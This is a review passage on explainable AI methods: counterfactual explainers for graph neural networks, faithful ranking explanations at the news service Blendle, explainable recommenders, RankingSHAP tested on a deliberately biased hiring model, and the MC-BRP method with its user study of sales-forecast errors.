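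ATEX-CF takes candidate edges from adversarial attacks on GNNs, which often work by adding edges. Lucic and colleagues had named such attacks as a direction for future work. Ten methods were tested on six graphs, with at most five edge changes allowed. ATEX-CF had the best average rank across five measures (2.40), and CF-GNNExplainer came second (4.67). CF-GNNExplainer did well on the number of edits and their plausibility, but it was close to the slowest.

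De Sanctis and colleagues developed XPlore, which keeps the original gradient search but can also add edges and change node features. They compared it with earlier methods on 18 datasets of whole graphs, following the test protocol of a 2023 survey of graph counterfactual explanations by Prado-Romero and colleagues. XPlore had the best or joint best success rate on 17 of the 18, while CF-GNNExplainer's rate ranged from 0.1% to 91%. CF-GNNExplainer was not designed for whole graphs, but XPlore also led by an average of 62 percentage points on five node-classification datasets.

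A version of XPlore that adds and deletes edges without changing features raised the success rate from 50% to 99.7% on a dataset of trees and cycles. Deleting an edge can break a cycle, but creating one requires adding an edge. On a dataset of proteins, adding edges made almost no difference (17.1% against 16.4%), and the rate rose to 65% only when features could change too.

De Sanctis and colleagues also repeat a criticism that the developers of a rival method, D4Explainer, made in 2023. Deleting edges can produce a graph unlike any in the training data, and the GNN may change its prediction for that reason alone. When De Sanctis and colleagues plotted counterfactual examples for trees, those from CF-GNNExplainer still lay among the trees, while XPlore's lay among the cycles. They concede that XPlore only reduces this problem, and its changes are often larger. Lučić argues in her thesis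 that the high accuracy on motif nodes shows that CF-GNNExplainer's examples are informative, not adversarial. This is reasonable evidence for the artificial graphs, but not for data without motifs.

*COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) takes up the plan to include node features by searching for changes to edges and features together. Silvestri and Tolomei also co-wrote the CF-GNNExplainer paper. On CiteSeer, a network of papers and citations, COMBINEX found a counterfactual example for every node with each of three types of GNN, while CF-GNNExplainer found one for 10.8%, 0% and 7.1% of nodes. With the first type, random edge changes succeeded slightly more often than CF-GNNExplainer (12.3%), but they altered 39% of the edges, compared with 7% for CF-GNNExplainer.

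COMBINEX won almost entirely by changing features. In its default form it altered about 3% of the feature values and practically no edges, and a variant that changed only features was just as successful. The experiment shows that on CiteSeer it is easier to change a prediction through features than through edges. It is weaker evidence about which method better identifies important links, because COMBINEX hardly changed any.

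Giorgi and colleagues also found CF-GNNExplainer slower than COMBINEX, taking 46 seconds compared with 8. They write that the way CF-GNNExplainer stores edges significantly limits its use on graphs of more than 30 to 35 nodes. This seems overstated, since the original experiments on BA-Shapes involved neighbourhoods averaging 304 nodes.

### Retests that disagree

Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, tested CF-GNNExplainer on two of the original graphs and two citation networks. On BA-Shapes, it succeeded for every node and removed 1.10 edges on average, compared with 61% of nodes and 2.39 edges in the original experiments. On Tree-Cycles, its success rate was 38.7%, about half the original figure. CF² had a lower success rate than CF-GNNExplainer on all four datasets.

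Cora and PubMed are citation networks like CiteSeer, yet CF-GNNExplainer succeeded for every node in both. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, an explanation took about a second. Some of the contrast with COMBINEX may be due to settings, since Giorgi and colleagues ran the earlier methods with the settings from the original papers, whereas Villia and colleagues chose settings for each dataset. Giorgi and colleagues also found that how thoroughly the GNN had been trained affected some explainers. On Cora, the deletions lowered the probability of the old prediction by only 0.137 on average, which suggests that many of these predictions were already uncertain and easy to change.

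The explanations were worse in the retest. Only 63.5% of the deleted edges touched the motif in BA-Shapes, and 58.9% in Tree-Cycles. These figures would have been far higher if 96% and 94% of explanations had stayed wholly inside the motif, as they did in the original experiments.

Villia and colleagues also checked whether deleting only some of the edges in each explanation would have been enough. Their score is the share of subsets of the deleted edges that leave the prediction unchanged, so a low score means that many edges were unnecessary. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.5 on Tree-Cycles, where every explanation was a single edge and could not have been shorter. On Cora it scored 0.066, so nearly all the smaller deletions would also have changed the prediction. The method removed fewer than three edges on average on Cora, but this was often more than it needed to remove.

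These studies use different measures as well as different models. For example, "fidelity" means the share of unchanged predictions in the original paper, but the drop in the old prediction's probability in the retest. Villia and colleagues call for standard benchmarks. In a January 2026 profile by the University of Amsterdam, Lucic raises the more basic question of how anyone can know that an explanation of a prediction is good, and says that "the evaluation step is a large open problem in our research community."

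## Explaining recommendations and sales forecasts to the people who use them

Researchers can test an explanation by showing it to the people it is meant for. The papers on FOCUS and CF-GNNExplainer include no such test, but de Rijke had already co-written studies in which newspaper readers and supermarket staff saw explanations of an algorithm's output.

### What news readers wanted

Blendle, a Dutch start-up, sold news articles individually or by subscription. An algorithm chose a daily selection for each reader, and editors added the same must-reads for everyone. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), Ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues asked Blendle's users whether they wanted to know why the service had picked an article for them. Maartje ter Hoeve, who later worked on CF-GNNExplainer, was an intern at the company.

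The survey went to 541 users, and 120 replied. Sixty-five said they would find explanations useful, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and 5 didn't know. Ter Hoeve and colleagues conclude that a large majority want explanations. This is true of those who replied, but people who care about explanations were probably more likely to reply.

Respondents also rated three of five explanation designs, which ranged from a single sentence ("Because you like politics") to a bar chart of the author, newspaper and topic. They scored each design from 1 to 5 on whether they understood the explanation, had enough information, trusted the algorithm and were satisfied. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, no design did significantly better than another. The example explanations were not based on the respondents' own reading, so the scores mostly concern presentation.

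The team then ran an A/B test on all of Blendle's users for 24 days. One group could read a reason for each recommendation by hovering over an "i" icon, and the other group got no reasons. The group with reasons opened 0.33% more articles per user, but the difference was not significant. Only 9.8% of that group ever looked at a reason, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of reading one. It does suggest that most readers will not look for an explanation behind an icon, regardless of what they say in surveys.

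### LISTEN: finding the feature that moves an article

Blendle's reasons in that test were justifications, meaning plausible statements based on comparing an article with the reader's habits. Nobody had checked them against the ranking algorithm. One was "Because you seem to like a long read every now and then", but article length is not among the nine features that ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018) list for Blendle's algorithm in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*. They developed LISTEN ("listwise explainer") to give reasons based on what the algorithm does.

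LISTEN changes an article's features and observes whether the article moves in the ranking. The paper illustrates this with three articles and an invented formula:

score = 0.2 × x₀ + 0.3 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂

The features x₀ and x₁ range from 0 to 1, and x₂ ranges from 0.6 to 1. The top article has a value of 1 for each feature and scores 1.0, while the next article scores between 0.7 and 0.8. x₂ contributes the most to the top article's score, but lowering it to 0.6 only reduces the score to 0.8, which keeps the article in first place. Lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the score to 0.7, and the article drops to second. LISTEN therefore reports x₁ as the reason for the article's position, whereas an explanation of the score alone would have reported x₂.

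To measure how much a ranking has changed, LISTEN uses a correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list:

τ = [2 / (N − 1)] × [the sum of C(i) / (i − 1) for ranks i = 2 to N] − 1

N is the number of articles, and C(i) is the number of articles that are above the new ranking's i-th article in both the old and new rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With three articles, swapping the bottom two gives 0.5 and swapping the top two gives 0.

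Because trying every possible value would take too long, LISTEN has a training phase with data from 100 users, in which it tries up to about 20 values per feature and keeps a selection of those that disrupt the rankings most. For a new ranking, it tries only these values, changing one feature of one article at a time, and picks the three features with the lowest average correlation. Blendle then shows the reader a sentence for each feature that moved the article up. It hides features that moved the article down, because readers would find it odd to be told they got an article despite disliking its topic.

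Even so, LISTEN needed about 30 seconds per article on a laptop. Ter Hoeve and colleagues trained a neural network, Q-LISTEN, which could imitate LISTEN's output in about a millisecond with 98.7% accuracy. Readers therefore saw Q-LISTEN's explanations rather than LISTEN's own, though the two were apparently close.

There is less evidence that the explanations are faithful to the algorithm. It comes from the test on the invented formula, where the right answers were known and LISTEN usually found them. Most of the errors were on the middle article, for which two features mattered almost equally. The paper has no comparable test on Blendle's real algorithm. Changing one feature at a time also misses cases where two features matter only in combination, although Blendle had chosen its features to be uncorrelated.

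A 14-day A/B test compared Q-LISTEN's reasons with the old justifications and found no significant difference in reading behaviour. Ter Hoeve and colleagues had not wanted to change what people read, so they took this as a sign that the method was safe to use. They did not ask readers whether the new reasons were easier to understand.

In the earlier Blendle test, readers most often looked at the reason for must-reads, which editors had chosen for everyone. Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen likewise note in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* that both personalization and editorial selection shape the news that readers see. An explanation of the algorithm therefore covers only part of why readers see particular stories.

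### Reasons that come with the recommendation

LISTEN explains an existing ranking, but de Rijke also worked on recommenders that produce a reason together with the suggestion. In *Social Collaborative Viewpoint Regression with Explainable Recommendations*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2017) predicted ratings on the review sites Yelp and Epinions from "viewpoints", which combine a concept, a topic and a positive or negative sentiment. For example, a review that praises a grocery shop for stocking everything needed for a Korean dish yields the viewpoint "grocery, Korean dish, positive".

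The model estimates how strongly each viewpoint applies to a business and how each user tends to rate businesses with that viewpoint. The ratings of people the user trusts also influence the second estimate. The probability of a given rating is then

P(rating) = the sum over all viewpoints of (the viewpoint's share for the business × the user's probability of giving that rating under the viewpoint)

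On the 2013 Yelp data, this reduced the average error to 0.744, from 0.894 for an earlier method that used social connections but not sentiment. Ren and colleagues also checked the explanations of 100 recommendations by hand. The sentiment was right in 89.3% of cases, but the topic was right in only 56.9%. They left a user study for later.

In *Explainable Outfit Recommendation with Joint Outfit Matching and Comment Generation*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2018) collected photographs of about 200,000 outfits, along with a million comments, from Polyvore, a fashion website, and trained a neural network on them. Given a top, the network ranks trousers and skirts by how well they match it and writes a short comment on each pair, such as "love the color combination". The matching and writing parts use the same image features, and training them together improved the recommendations. The network ranked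 a bottom that users had paired with the top above a random one 64.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% when trained without the comments.

Such a reason may or may not reflect how the model decided, depending on how the two are connected. In Ren's model they are directly connected, because the predicted rating is a sum over the viewpoints, although the words attached to a viewpoint may describe it badly. In Lin's network, one part calculates the match and another writes the comment, and training rewards the comment only for resembling what Polyvore users wrote. The network could therefore write "love the pink" about a pair it had matched by shape. It sometimes wrote "nice bag" when it had seen only a top and a bottom, because Polyvore users often commented on whole outfits. The comments are justifications of the kind LISTEN was meant to replace, although Lin and colleagues say they can be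 regarded as explanations. A comment about colour could be tested directly by changing the colour in the photograph and seeing whether the match score falls.

### RankingSHAP and a biased hiring model

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, returned to explaining rankings after the fact. They write that listwise feature attribution, which scores each feature's importance to a whole ranking, was unexplored except for one earlier method. They don't mention LISTEN, which had done something similar six years earlier, though RankingSHAP improves on LISTEN in one respect by considering features in combination.

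It builds on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players in a game. RankingSHAP hides some of the features by giving every item in the list the same substitute values, so those features can no longer tell the items apart. It then measures how closely the resulting ranking agrees with the original. The importance of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum over all sets S of other features of w(S) × average[g(S with i) − g(S)]

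Here g is the agreement when only the features in brackets are visible, and the average is over different substitute values. The weight w(S) is |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number of features in the set S.

Suppose a model ranks job candidates by skills and experience. The agreement is 0 with both hidden, 0.6 with only skills visible, 0.2 with only experience visible, and 1 with both visible. Skills add 0.6 on their own and 0.8 when experience is already visible, so their importance is the average, 0.7. The same calculation gives experience an importance of 0.3.

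Heuss and colleagues deliberately built two biases into a hiring model and tested the method on it. The model adds up scores for skills, experience and grades, and multiplies the total by 0.1 for anyone who doesn't meet the job requirements. Graduates of one university are exempt from this penalty, while graduates of another have their total multiplied by 0.7. In one test, the best candidate came from the second university. Her total fell from 2.27 to 1.59, which put her behind two weaker candidates with 2.18 and 1.67.

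RankingSHAP gave the university more importance in this ranking than in an ordinary one. Two other methods did not. One explained each candidate's score separately, and the other selected the two most useful features. However, RankingSHAP also gave the university more importance when candidates came from countries with different grading systems, where the grades can't be interpreted without knowing the university. A high value is therefore a reason to check for bias but doesn't prove it.

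On two standard search datasets, RankingSHAP misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.1 and 0.7 ranks, compared with 1.2 and 13.2 for the best alternatives. This comparison favours RankingSHAP, since the reference values were more thorough estimates of the same quantity that it calculates. It is good evidence that the approximation works, but not that people find the values helpful. Heuss and colleagues acknowledge that such values can be hard to interpret, and say the most important next step is to test how useful they are in practice.

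### MC-BRP: explaining a bad sales forecast

The group did carry out such a study at the supermarket company Ahold Delhaize. Its analysts forecast sales with simple methods based on past figures, and the company was interested in more complex models. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) focused on cases where such a model gets a forecast badly wrong. They cite Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often abandon it for a human forecaster, even after seeing it outperform the human.

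The model was a tree ensemble that predicted a store's sales over four weeks from 45 features. It learned from 2010–2013 data and was very accurate on data from 2014 and 2015, explaining 96% of the variation. Lucic and colleagues called an error large if it exceeded

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are below Q₁ and a quarter are above Q₃. About 4% of forecasts had errors this large.

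Their method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), looks for input values that would have produced a reasonable forecast:

1. It picks the five most important features with LIME, a feature-importance method.
2. For each feature, it draws 10,000 random values from the range that is normal among well-predicted cases, and substitutes each value into the store's record.
3. It runs the model on every altered record and keeps those for which the forecast is reasonably close to the store's actual sales.
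4. It reports a range for each feature, from one standard deviation below the average of the kept values to one above, and says whether the forecast tends to rise or fall with the feature.

In the paper's example, all five values are too high.

| Feature | Store's value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,160.67 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
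| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Employees | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor surface | 2,013.60 | 972 to 1,725 |

An analyst can see that this store is unusually large and busy. The aim is to forecast sales accurately rather than change them, so the ranges are not advice to cut staff or floor space.

The analyst could not have learned this from LIME alone. It gave nearly the same features for good and bad forecasts, with advertising costs making up 18.7% of the top features for good forecasts and 18.8% for bad ones. Test users at Ahold Delhaize could not make sense of questions about errors with only LIME's output.

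A range is less certain than a counterfactual example because MC-BRP changes one feature at a time, so moving all five into their ranges may not give a reasonable forecast. Values outside the ranges are also a weak sign of a large error. All five were out of range for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Since large errors are rare, about 12 in 13 records with all five values out of range had a reasonable forecast.

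### What 75 people made of the explanations

The study had 75 participants from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam, including data scientists, personnel strategists and senior executives. All saw a short tutorial, a plot of predicted against actual sales and a chart of how often large errors occurred. Then 44 received MC-BRP explanations and 31 received none.

The group with explanations answered three test questions. Two gave them a store's values and the explanation and asked whether the forecast would have a large error. On each, 84.1% answered correctly. The third told them that the error was large and asked how the values would have to change to make the forecast reasonable, and 75.0% got this right. (The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2%, which would fit 42 participants better than 44.)

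These results show that most people could read the table, but not that they could predict the model's errors in general. Everyone saw the same few examples, and a participant who only looked for out-of-range values would often be wrong on real data. There was also no comparison with the control group on these questions, because preliminary testing had shown that the questions confused people without explanations. Lucic and colleagues asked that group only whether they had enough information to tell why an error had or hadn't occurred.

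Both groups also rated four statements before and after. People who had seen explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why the model makes large errors. This was true of company staff and university participants separately. There was no significant difference in whether people trusted the model, thought its output was mostly reasonable, or would support using it.

Lucic and colleagues recruited the group with explanations first and the control group later, so they did not assign people to the groups at random. This is less worrying because the groups' initial attitudes did not differ significantly. A bigger problem is that the study did not compare the explanations with another kind, since any relevant information about the stores might have made people feel that they understood more. The question put to the control group may also have widened the gap by drawing their attention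 to what they had not been told.

### Whether unchanged trust is a failure

Lucic and colleagues tested whether explanations promote trust, and found that MC-BRP's explanations did not. The explanations also did little to help the company persuade people to adopt a complex model. Among participants who saw explanations, the company's own staff, the method's intended users, were less willing than the university participants to trust the model or support its use.

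But more trust is only desirable if it is warranted. The participants had already seen how accurate the model was, and an explanation of one bad forecast gave them no reason to think it was more accurate than that. The explanation could also have lowered their trust by drawing attention to a mistake, but the study found no significant drop either. With only 75 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

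It would be more useful if analysts relied on the model for ordinary stores and double-checked its forecasts for unusual ones. General questions about trust can't show whether they do this, and MC-BRP can't directly help them do it, because it needs the actual sales figures and so works only once those are known. Lucic and colleagues proposed letting the model decline to forecast when a store's values are unusual, and measuring how that affects trust. Lučić also lists in her thesis a 2021 workshop paper with Kim de Bie and Haned on estimating and explaining how trustworthy an individual forecast is.
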